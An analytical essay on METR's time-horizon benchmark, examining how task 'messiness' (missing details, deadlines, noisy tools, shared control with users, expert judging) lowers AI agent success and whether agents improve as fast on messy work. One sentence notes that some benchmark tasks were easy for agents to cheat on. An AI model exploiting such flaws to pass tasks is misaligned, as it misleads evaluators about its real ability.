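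METR's contractors also read every run by every model on five groups of tasks: training machine-learning models, reverse-engineering software, cybersecurity contests, tasks that require an agent to know its own limits, and tasks that involve beating an opponent's strategy. METR chose these groups because newer models had improved on them, so they are not a representative sample of messy tasks. Even on these tasks, agents had trouble when they had no easy way to check their answers and when they needed to look for useful information, which they often failed to do. Both conditions resemble messiness factors.

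In one task, agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface and were told that a file in their environment explained it. They typically guessed the interface's addresses and opened the file only after getting an error message. In a cybersecurity contest, they had to open a text file with an unknown encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies a file's type.

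Reading the file or running one command would have been enough to solve these problems, and any of these agents could have done either. In the interface task, an agent could recover from a wrong guess because it produced an error message, but a wrong guess about what a client wants may go unnoticed until the client sees the finished work.

Newer models did better with at least one kind of vagueness. One task asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o considered only buildings completed that year, while o1-preview correctly included older ones. METR treats this as progress in logical problem solving, but it also shows that a newer model may correctly handle an ambiguity that an earlier one got wrong.

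These observations support the regression, but they are not fully independent of it. METR's staff had already watched agents of this generation work. If they made missing feedback a messiness factor because they had seen agents struggle without it, the transcripts and the regression partly reflect the same experience. Both also describe old models. METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since it published the paper.

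### Witkin's 30% figure

Witkin argues that METR should have led with the messier half of its tasks, because no model succeeded at more than 30% of them. He adds that the benchmark would have had far less influence if it had.

The 30% figure mixes the effects of messiness and length, because messier tasks also tend to be longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published its results in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. From these two figures, the time-horizon formula gives it a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task, 20% on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task. If many tasks in the messier half took people several hours, it would have scored poorly on them even if messiness had no effect. METR's regression is a better measure of the level gap because it accounts for task length.

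The figure also went out of date quickly. A later version of METR's paper included o3 and reported results for tasks that take people less than an hour. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on these shorter tasks rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner halves. Since a success rate can't start below zero, it must have reached at least 40% in the messier half.

The 30% limit also looks implausible for o3 on messy tasks of all lengths. The model succeeded at 65% of HCAST attempts and 40% of RE-Bench attempts, or about 63% across the 104 tasks. To reach that average with only 30% on the messier half, it would have needed about 97% on the cleaner half. This calculation assumes equal halves and weights every task equally, whereas METR's plot gives less weight to tasks from large families. Even so, the 30% figure fits the models of early 2025 much better than o3.

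METR disclosed the result. The paper's introduction lists "much lower" performance on messier tasks among the limitations of current systems. It also says that differences between benchmark tasks and real work cast doubt on whether rapid improvement will carry over. Witkin credits METR with being open about its unrealistic tasks, and complains mainly that it didn't make the problem prominent enough. He has a point, because someone who sees only the famous graph might assume that an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing any one-hour job.

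A time horizon for the messier tasks alone would have been more useful than a single percentage, which depends heavily on how many long tasks the group contains. The comparison with length allows a rough estimate of that horizon. If the messier half scored two points above average for messiness, its tasks would be as hard for agents as tasks of average messiness that are four times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would then fall from 59 minutes to about 15, which is a large reduction but a smaller one than the 30% figure might suggest.

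Witkin also goes much further than his point about the headline requires. In the comments on his article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, a reader argued that METR's graph contains some information and should change people's views at least a little. Witkin apparently replied that "the proper update is zero", because the signal is too noisy to show how much or how fast AI is improving. But the messiness data don't look like noise, because different models do worse than expected on the same tasks, and a crude count of messiness factors predicts part of the pattern. These regularities are weak evidence about month-long projects, but they show that METR's success rates contain usable information.

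### Other explanations for the gap

Messiness scores may partly reflect the tasks' subjects. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the 2025 suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, and that HCAST tasks of about this length are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours but at none on the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model in cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous. If METR's raters also gave cybersecurity tasks high messiness scores, a weakness in that subject would appear in the regression as an effect of messiness.

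Models from several companies struggled with the same tasks, which one company's training choices could not easily explain. But the companies may have trained their models on similar material, which would give the models the same weakness. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) treats the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in time horizons, partly because the mix of topics and messiness varies with task length. Subject matter is hard to rule out as an explanation because, although METR could compare messy and clean tasks within each subject, some of those groups would be tiny with fewer than 100 HCAST tasks.

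If METR's human times are too short for messy tasks, it predicts too high a success rate for agents on those tasks, and messiness appears to explain why they fall short. This could easily happen, since METR leaves out failed attempts and had to estimate some of the times. Witkin adds that the suite has only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people from METR's professional network. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and he objects that hourly pay rewarded slow work. But if the pay slowed people equally on clean and messy tasks, it would not create a messiness effect.

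If METR recorded one hour for a task that takes humans two, its prediction of agents' success rate would be about eight points too high, which is about as much as one messiness factor lowers the rate. Timing errors could explain the whole 39-point drop from the average task to the messiest only if METR had recorded about a thirtieth of the true human time for the messiest tasks, relative to average ones. Errors that large seem unlikely across many tasks, but smaller ones could explain part of the gap. When METR checked the human times in SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software repairs, four repairs labelled as taking less than 15 minutes took its contractors 33 minutes on average. METR had used an estimate of 3.9 minutes for that group, which is more than three doublings too low.

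Agents may also fail because a task is broken. A confusing description could earn a task a point for messiness and also cause failures that are weak evidence about real work, where an employee could ask a colleague what the description means. A scoring error could reject correct answers. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53. It changed the definitions of 40 tasks and the human times of 26, including 13 where it changed both. Flaws were therefore common enough to affect the regression. They could also make the effect of messiness look smaller, because some of the tasks were easy to cheat on and METR's announcement doesn't break the changes down by messiness.

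Some tasks may have been too easy for agents because the answers were public. Witkin confirmed 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite and checked them against METR's ratings of this risk. Eleven families had tasks with public solutions, and another ten had tasks that were public but whose solutions were not. Models may have seen some of this material in training. If the tasks with public solutions were mostly clean, memorised answers would raise success on clean tasks and make messiness look more harmful than it is. METR could test this by repeating the regression without the 11 families that have public solutions.

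Several of these explanations could apply to the same task. A cybersecurity puzzle, for example, might be messy, poorly timed and badly described. Messiness probably has some effect of its own, since the transcripts show agents failing in ways that it would explain. But the eight-point slope also reflects whatever else tends to accompany messiness in METR's suite, so it doesn't show how much adding one messiness factor to an otherwise unchanged task would hurt performance.

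### No rerun on newer models

METR does not appear to have published a rerun of the regression on its revised suite or on models newer than o3 and o4-mini. Its announcement of the revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, describes 73 additional tasks and new estimates for 14 models but doesn't mention messiness. The online post with GPT-5.4's ratings comes closest to a check, but it compared each factor with results separately, so it does not repeat METR's test.

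A rerun would need to account for newer models solving many of the tasks almost every time. If each messiness factor reduces the odds of success by the same proportion, one factor lowers an agent's chance of success by eight percentage points when it would otherwise be 50%, but by less than two points when it would otherwise be 95%. METR's slope could therefore shrink just because the tasks had become easy. To find out whether messiness still affects newer agents as much, METR would have to compare odds of success rather than percentage points, or test the agents on tasks that are both harder and messier.

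## Which kinds of messiness hurt agents most?

METR's slope of eight percentage points per messiness factor is an average, so it doesn't show which factors lower success most. Suppose the 16 factors were equally common and unrelated. The slope would be about eight if every factor lowered success by eight points, but also if five factors lowered it by 26 points each and the other 11 had no effect. The slope also depends on how common each factor is. Hardly any task requires self-improvement, so that factor would barely affect the slope even if it made every such task impossible.

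METR's tasks differ in many ways at once, so comparing tasks that have a messiness factor with tasks that lack it doesn't isolate that factor's effect. A better test is to change one property of a task and run the same agent on both versions.

Several groups ran experiments of this kind in 2025 and 2026. They removed details from instructions, set deadlines, made tools unreliable, or left part of the work to a user. These changes can also make a task take people longer, and the experiments compare success rates without adjusting for that. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that adding necessary steps to tasks made agents do worse, with planning and memory errors becoming dominant. The results below may therefore partly reflect length, an effect that METR's regression is meant to remove.

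### Missing details

*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that software requests often leave out critical details, such as how the system is configured or what the program should do. The programmer with the slow checkout page could ask the manager whether the fraud check has to stay, and an agent could do the same if it noticed that detail was missing.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice when they lack information they need. They hid three to five pieces of information in each of 150 repairs to real software and 150 database queries. In 42% of cases the information was absent, in 36% the instructions were ambiguous, and in 22% they contradicted each other. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a missing detail only if asked about it. The table shows the results for the software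 repairs. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all details | Solved with details missing, questions allowed | Share of gaps the agent asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Much of the size of these drops comes from the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. If Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 36.2% chance of asking about each gap, and a task has 3.8 gaps on average, it will find them all in about 2% of attempts. Over three attempts, that rises to about 6%. Since Gemini solves only 85% of tasks even with all the details, its expected score is about 5%, which is close to its actual score.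 A more informative result is that no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks.

Agents can spot many gaps only after they start work. On the database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Exploring can also mislead an agent. In a large codebase, it may find a plausible way to do the job and commit to it before realising that it needs to ask a question.

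*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a less severe experiment, which gives a better idea of ordinary omissions. The researchers deleted one or two pieces of information from 75 software repair tasks to make 100 incomplete versions, without requiring every deletion to cause failure. In their trials, agents always failed on 31 of the versions, had mixed results on 34, and reliably worked out the missing information on 35.

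| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Missing details lowered these models' scores by 14 to 24 percentage points. GPT-5.2 often asked for the details and recovered the full loss, while the other three rarely asked and recovered little or nothing. (GPT-5.2's score of 91% is above its score with complete instructions, but the difference is small and the two groups have slightly different mixes of tasks.) The overall drop depends on the mix of harmful and harmless deletions, which the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how much the average vague request lowers performance. OpenAI also tried shortened prompts on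 GDPval, its benchmark of professional work.

Pu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on tasks where an agent must choose among many software tools. Agents solved between 31% and 49% of these tasks when the deleted information was about the goal, the constraints or where to find the inputs. They solved 75% to 92% when it was about the context, such as which team should receive a report. However, the context percentages are consistent with a sample of only 12 tasks, and those deletions may have been easier to work around.

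On these tool-use tasks, a second missing piece of the instructions lowered success less than the first. Averaged over five models, the success rate was 96% with complete instructions, about 51% with one piece missing and 39% with two. This comparison is rough because the versions with one and two missing pieces come from different tasks. But it suggests that the effects of messiness factors may not simply add up, and that assuming a linear relationship could overstate the difficulty of very messy work.

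Vague wording can hurt agents more than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made a confident wrong guess when a phrase such as "the file" replaced a file's name, but might notice the gap when the name was deleted entirely. Agents also responded to how busy the user seemed. When the instructions said the user was ready to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and asking raised its average partial score by 26 percentage points. When the user was busy and didn't want interruptions, as a real manager is more likely to be, it asked 124 questions and gained 17 points.

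Agents may fail to ask questions, or they may ask and then use the answers poorly. An earlier experiment, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), helps to separate these problems. It shortened 500 descriptions of software faults and found that models did not ask questions unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. For the stronger model, most of the loss in performance came from not asking. These models are now old, and the prompt told them to ask, whereas a worker usually has to judge alone when to ask.

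It seems that developers can train agents to notice gaps. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking well-aimed questions, and it then solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. Scale Labs lists newer results for their benchmark, with Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. These headline scores may not measure what the pass rates in the first table measure, so they don't show how much of the loss newer models have recovered.

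### Deadlines and unreliable surroundings

In most benchmarks, nothing happens while the agent is thinking. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which the clock keeps running, so messages arrive, friends suggest another time, and shops cancel orders as the agent works. The phone has 12 apps, and annotators wrote 800 tasks for it, 160 for each of five skills. Two further groups reuse a sample of 160 tasks in a changed environment.

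| Group | Example or change | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Update the ages of many contacts | 69.2% | 57.9% | 39.2% |
| Search | Find the city where most friends live | 79.6% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| Ambiguity | Book daily yoga and report any conflicts | 51.9% | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Adaptability | Rebook a viewing if a friend suggests another time | 40.4% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
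| Time | Order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes | 0.0% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Noise | Tools fail at random and irrelevant messages arrive | 35.4% | 27.7% | 20.4% |
| Agent2Agent | Other agents control the apps | 17.9% | 27.9% | 20.4% |

The first five groups in the table contain different tasks, so the table's order, with deadlines at the bottom, isn't a reliable ranking of kinds of messiness. The adaptability tasks might be harder than the search tasks even if nothing changed during them. The ambiguity tasks are also easier than real ambiguous work in one respect, because their prompts ask the agent to report problems. An average human annotator can solve every task.

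Froger and colleagues tested the effect of delay directly by running the same deadline tasks in a mode where the model's thinking took no simulated time. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. Delay matters so much because each task has to fit into about five minutes, and an action with a set time must come no more than five seconds early or 25 seconds late. If an agent thinks for a minute when it is due to order a cab, it misses that window and fails the task.

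GPT-5 did worse on the deadline tasks when it reasoned more, completing 5.2% with minimal reasoning, 2.3% on its low setting and none on its high setting. On the execution tasks, which have no such deadlines, the same settings scored 31.9%, 52.7% and 69.2%. The extra reasoning that makes an agent better at static work can make it too slow to help an engineer who has three minutes to withdraw a faulty release. This weakness depends partly on computing speed, so faster hardware would reduce it without improving the model's judgment. Letting agents issue several commands at once raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score only from 8.1% to 9.5%.

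Unreliable surroundings hurt agents for reasons other than speed. Froger and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet one set of tasks at four levels of noise, such as failed commands and stray emails. It solved 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the benchmark's usual level and 8.1% at the highest. The small rise at the second level is probably chance. A little noise did no visible harm, but the highest level cut the success rate by about three-quarters.

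The noise and Agent2Agent groups start from the same 160 tasks, so they can also be compared directly. GPT-5 (high) did about twice as well with unreliable tools as when it had to work through other agents, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did equally well in both conditions. How much worse one kind of mess is than another therefore depends on the model. These models all date from 2025, so the paper's best overall score, 42.1% for GPT-5 (high), doesn't show what agents can do now.

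### Sharing control with a user

Some jobs require the agent to get another person to act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates technical support at a phone company. The agent can change the customer's account, for example by enabling roaming, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. A language model plays the customer, using a simulated phone with 30 functions.

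GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each attempted 114 support tasks in two ways. In one, the agent had to guide a customer. In the other, it controlled both the account and the phone, with no customer involved. Having to guide the customer lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points, to 34%, and o4-mini's by 25 points, to 42%.

The two conditions differ in slightly more than who operates the phone. The agent working alone also had a clearer goal, because it received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success. In three of the 50 conversations that annotators read, the simulated customer's mistakes made the task impossible. Errors at that rate could explain about six points of the drop, but probably not the full 18 or 25.

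In a further test, the agent received the full list of steps but still had to lead the customer through them. Both models did better than in the ordinary version, and o4-mini improved more. Part of the difficulty must therefore be diagnosing the problem during a conversation, one answer at a time. Agents also tended to do better with an office administrator who was comfortable with a phone than with a retired librarian who got flustered and shared information only when asked.

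Working alone raised success by 30 to 40 percentage points on tasks that needed few actions, but by less than 20 on tasks that needed many. With a customer involved, success was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions, so it could not fall much further. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both came out in April 2025, and newer models may be much better at guiding people.

### Work that people judge

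The programmer's repair to the checkout page could pass every test and still leave the shop with code that nobody wants to maintain. In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, which is based on whether an expert would accept and use the result. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects and passed the maintainers' tests about 38% of the time. But when METR reviewed its work by hand, none of the solutions could be merged without changes. Common faults were inadequate tests for the new code, formatting that broke the project's rules, and poor overall code quality.

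METR scored the same work in two ways, so the fall from 38% to zero comes from a difference in standards. It doesn't show that an agent works worse when a person will judge the result. A program could also detect some of the faults, since it can check formatting and measure how much of the code the tests cover. An agent clearly told to meet those standards might have met more of them.

A yes or no also doesn't show how much work remained. A solution that needs ten minutes of tidying counts as unfit to merge, just like one that needs a rewrite, even though only the first is useful to a maintainer. With only 18 tasks, the margin of error on the 38% is roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. The result is a good reason to distrust a test score as a measure of finished work, but it describes one model from February 2025. METR's judgment tasks of November 2026 also relied on experts,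 but they were separate tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of human scoring.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that agents do best on software tasks that require few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. Agents do better on MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, than on METR's own suite. METR suggests this may be because MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification to check their work against, or because AI companies already train their models on similar tasks.

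These explanations lead to different expectations about messy work. If agents succeed because they can check their answers, then a company could make a messy job easier by writing a good test for it, even if the job was unlike anything in the model's training. If they succeed because the tasks are familiar, a test would help much less with an unusual job. The two explanations are hard to separate because it is easiest for companies to train models on tasks that a program can score. An experiment could separate them by giving agents familiar and unfamiliar tasks, each with and without a way to check the answer.

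The June 2026 online post that used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks provided a weaker test of Greenblatt's account. For two Anthropic models (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), it compared success on each task with the success predicted from the task's length, as METR had done. The ratings covered how easy the task was to check, how much it needed new ideas, and combinations of the two, including one modelled on Greenblatt's description.

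Before running the full analysis, the author named three factors as the most promising. One was whether a task had an easy way to check progress and required no new ideas. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what the author expected. Among a longer list of factors, only one had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and only on one of three measures. That factor was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

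This is weak evidence against Greenblatt, because nearly all the tasks in METR's suite are software tasks that a program can score, and the suite leaves out most of the work he compares them with. His claim might be right about the difference between fixing a bug and planning a conference but explain little about the difference between two bugs. The post's author still believes that agents' abilities are uneven, and suspects that the main causes are how close a task is to the training data and whether an agent can improve its answer in small steps.

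In METR's regression, messiness explained a quarter of the remaining variation in success. This result and the post's could both be correct, because factors that are too weak to detect individually can have a detectable effect when combined. If 16 unrelated factors contributed equally to METR's result, each would explain about 1.6% of the variation, which is a correlation of 0.125. With 150 tasks, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, so a study would miss an effect of that size more often than not. It would need about 500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The two analyses also used different factors and different generations of models.

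### A partial ranking

The table below compares odds of success instead of percentage points because the agents started from different success rates. A value of 0.5 means the change halved the odds. For missing details, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, while the other values are averages over single attempts, so only large differences mean much.

| Change to the task | Models | Odds of success multiplied by |
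|---|---|---|
| Three to five critical details missing, questions allowed | Four models from 2026 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Thinking time counts toward a short deadline | GPT-5 (high) | 0 |
| Thinking time counts toward a short deadline | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.24 |
| One or two details missing, no questions | Four models from late 2025 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Heavy noise | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.19 |
| Usual noise | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.69 |
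| A user operates part of the system | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 0.36 to 0.48 |
| One more METR messiness factor, at the same task length | METR's average | 0.72 |

Missing critical details and short deadlines did the most harm, but the researchers chose how severe to make them. Noise ranks near the bottom of the table at one setting and near the top at another, so the rankings apply only to the severities tested. A deadline of a day instead of five minutes would probably not trouble these agents at all.

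The evidence best supports ranking missing details first. Three experiments with models from several companies found that missing details caused large drops in performance, and most of the models rarely asked the questions that would have helped. The deadline result comes from one benchmark and depends partly on how fast the models run. Noise and shared control can't be ranked against each other because no model took both tests. Human scoring doesn't belong in the ranking because METR's comparison kept the task the same and changed only the standard for judging it.

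These experiments bear on only five of METR's 16 factors: dynamic environments, real-time coordination, unclear scoring, information seeking and scoring that isn't purely automatic. There seem to be no comparable experiments on the other 11. The most important omissions are novel situations and the lack of a way to check an answer, because Greenblatt's account depends on both. The rest are limited resources, environments that are hard to reset, irreversible mistakes, difficult counterfactuals, opponents who exploit weaknesses, answers that must serve an unstated purpose, real-life sources, self-modification and self-improvement.

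## Do agents improve as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones?

In METR's 2025 data, Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no evidence of a plateau that affected only the messier ones. If this also holds for real work, agents reach a given level of performance later on messy tasks but improve about as fast. However, the test was small, and even its messier tasks were fairly clean. It gives good evidence against a complete stall on such tasks, but it could easily have missed a substantial slowdown.

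### Similar trends in both halves

METR grouped the rated tasks by messiness score and by whether they were shorter or longer than one hour. It then plotted each group's average success rate against the models' release dates. Messy tasks tend to be longer, so without the split by length, a model that had just begun to manage hour-long tasks could appear to have made a breakthrough on messy ones.

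On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the cleaner and the messier half between January 2023 and May 2025. Longer tasks are less useful for this comparison because early models had little chance of completing them, whether clean or messy. Lee puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at four minutes.

Agents' success on the messier tasks rose by 40 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had stopped improving on messy work while still improving on clean work. Showing that they improved equally fast on both kinds is much harder than showing that they improved on the messier tasks.

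### How large a difference could the test have missed?

A rough calculation shows how little the test can say about equal rates. Assume that each half contains 25 independent short tasks, and that in each half agents went from always failing to always succeeding at ten of them. Both halves then show a rise of 40 points. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, each rise has a standard error of about 10 points, and the difference between the two rises has a standard error of

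√(0.4 × 0.6 / 25 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 25) ≈ 0.14, or 14 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −27 to +27 points. Success on messy tasks in general could therefore have risen by 20, 40 or 60 points, and a sample of this size could still show equal rises.

If success rose by 40 percentage points on clean tasks and only 20 on messy ones, a test with 25 tasks in each half would detect the difference about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 80 short tasks in each half. METR rated only 104 tasks, including the long ones, and many belong to families of similar tasks, which makes the effective number smaller.

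METR acknowledges this problem in general terms in its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons. It says that building tasks and timing people on them was so expensive that the researchers did only the work needed for a sufficiently robust main result, which left too little data for some analyses of subsets. METR adds that the error bars become very wide without the short SWAA tasks, which it left out of the messiness ratings.

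Those short tasks help because a slope is easier to measure over a wide range of task lengths. The longest tasks in the full suite are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. In HCAST, where tasks run from one minute to 30 hours, the ratio is 1,800. Between one minute and one hour, where both halves rose by 40 points, it is only 60.

### A narrow range of messiness

The two halves also differ too little in messiness to show much about very messy work. The average score across all the rated tasks was 3.2, so the halves might have averaged about 2 and 4.5, a difference of only two and a half factors.

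A small slowdown for each factor could go unnoticed in this range but matter a lot outside it. If each additional factor made the doubling time 5% longer, a doubling time of seven months at a score of 2 would become 7.9 months at a score of 4.5. That 13% difference between the halves would be smaller than the uncertainty in METR's overall trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for the full suite, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. For a research paper with a score of 12, the middle of METR's estimate, the doubling time would be 11.4 months.

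No evidence supports the 5% figure, which could equally be zero or 10%. The example only shows that similar trends at scores of 2 and 4.5 do not establish the trend at 12. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not rule out meaningfully slower trends on the tasks an AI would need to do to automate software engineers' jobs.

METR prefers tasks that models may master within one or two years, which could also make the trends look alike. If METR judges this well, models will improve on both its clean and its messy tasks at about that pace. METR would probably leave out a messy task that looked hopeless for the next five years, so the results for the messier half would not reflect models' lack of progress on it.

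### What the two gaps would cost

A simple formula converts a level gap into a delay. If agents' horizon is g times shorter on messy tasks, and both horizons double every T months, agents reach any given horizon on messy tasks later by

delay = T × log₂(g).

With g = 10 and T = 3.6 months, the delay is 3.6 × 3.32, or about 12 months. With the seven-month doubling time of METR's 2025 paper, the same tenfold gap gives a delay of 23 months. In either case the delay stays constant, so a forecaster who knew the size of the gap could add the delay to the date.

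If the doubling times differ, the level gap itself grows:

gap after t months = g × 2^(t/T_clean − t/T_messy).

The table compares two cases that both start with a tenfold gap between the clean and messy horizons. In the first, both horizons double every 3.6 months. In the second, the messy horizon doubles only every 7.2 months. The delay is the time from the date in the first column until agents' horizon on messy tasks reaches the horizon they had on clean tasks at that date.

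| Months from now | Gap, shared doubling time | Delay, shared doubling time | Gap, messy tasks at half speed | Delay, messy tasks at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 12 months | 10 times | 24 months |
| 12 | 10 times | 12 months | 32 times | 36 months |
| 24 | 10 times | 12 months | about 100 times | 48 months |
| 36 | 10 times | 12 months | 320 times | 60 months |

In the half-speed case, the delay grows by a month every month. This would be hard to see at first, because the gap between messy and clean horizons would take more than seven months to double. METR reports that the error bars on a model's horizon have usually covered a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. Errors partly cancel when models attempt the same tasks, but messy and clean horizons come from different tasks. Naam argues that a gap between real work and forecasts, at an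 80% success rate, widened between June and October 2026. In the half-speed case, a gap would widen by a factor of only 1.5 in four months, so records would have to be very precise to show it.

A performance gap between clean and messy tasks, measured at one date, doesn't show how it arose. Agents may always have been behind by a factor of ten on messy tasks, or they may have performed equally well on both two years earlier and then improved half as fast on messy ones. Both histories would produce the same gap today but imply very different futures, and measurements at several dates are needed to distinguish them.

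### Why the choice of scale matters

Whether agents improve equally fast on messy and clean tasks depends partly on how one measures improvement. METR's plot shows success in percentage points, while its time-horizon formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. Equal gains in log-odds are usually unequal in percentage points, as the table shows for a log-odds gain of 1.

| Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
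|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

Measured by success rate, an agent that at first completes 10% of messy tasks and 50% of clean ones would seem to improve almost twice as fast on the clean tasks, even if its log-odds of success rose by the same amount on both. A few years later, when it had nearly mastered the clean tasks, it would seem to improve faster on the messy ones.

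Success rates on both halves of METR's tasks rose by 40 percentage points, but these gains can differ in log-odds, depending on where each half started. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a 2025 comparison of benchmarks, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.6 in log-odds on METR's software and research suite. The table below uses that figure with invented starting rates.

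| Short tasks | Success, January 2023 to May 2025 | Gain in log-odds | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, cleaner half | 40% to 80% | 1.79 | 9.4 months |
| Case A, messier half | 5% to 45% | 2.74 | 6.1 months |
| Case B, cleaner half | 55% to 95% | 2.74 | 6.1 months |
| Case B, messier half | 15% to 55% | 1.94 | 8.7 months |

Agents improved faster on the messier tasks in case A and more slowly in case B, although every row shows the same rise of 40 points. METR could help distinguish these cases by publishing a separate time horizon and doubling time for each half, with confidence intervals. Real results also show similar point gains with different rates of improvement, though the difference is smaller. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports gains of 23 and 22 points on two groups of internal research tasks, but the second group started lower and gained more in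 log-odds, 1.28 against 1.05.

Log-odds are not a neutral measure either. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI research has no interval scale of capability, a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. He says benchmark scores measure something related to capability but clearly not identical to it.

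Time horizons have this problem too. Fithian found that difficulty for agents hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks in METR's suite. An agent might have a three-minute horizon on messy tasks and a 30-minute horizon on clean ones. If messy tasks follow the same curve, a small increase in ability would multiply its messy horizon several times but lengthen its clean horizon much less. The agent would appear to be catching up on messy work, but this apparent progress would slow once its messy horizon passed 30 minutes.

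Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by recording when agents first reached 20%, 40% and 60% success on clean tasks and on comparable messy tasks. If agents reached every threshold 12 months later on messy tasks, the delay would be steady, but delays of 12, 18 and 24 months would mean they were falling further behind. Replacing the percentages with log-odds would not change any of the dates. The comparison would still need enough tasks to date each threshold accurately, and tasks of similar length in both groups.

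### Computer use and self-driving

Comparing different kinds of work can show whether a large gap in how well agents perform usually comes with a gap in how fast they improve. For its 2025 comparison, METR used nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find published scores for many leading models. It also included data on Tesla's driver-assistance system, which it analysed with a different method.

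| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

Agents are far behind on computer use compared with the first group, but there is no clear difference in how fast they improve. METR put computer use about two years behind. This agrees with the formula for a constant delay, which gives 21 months for a 40-fold gap and 27 months for a 100-fold gap if the doubling time is four months.

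But the gap in computer use may have little to do with messiness. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop from screenshots, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined. An agent can misclick even when it knows exactly what to do. Better tools might fix such failures quickly, but they would not tell an agent which of a manager's unstated wishes matters most. METR adds that clicking might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the underlying structure of web pages.

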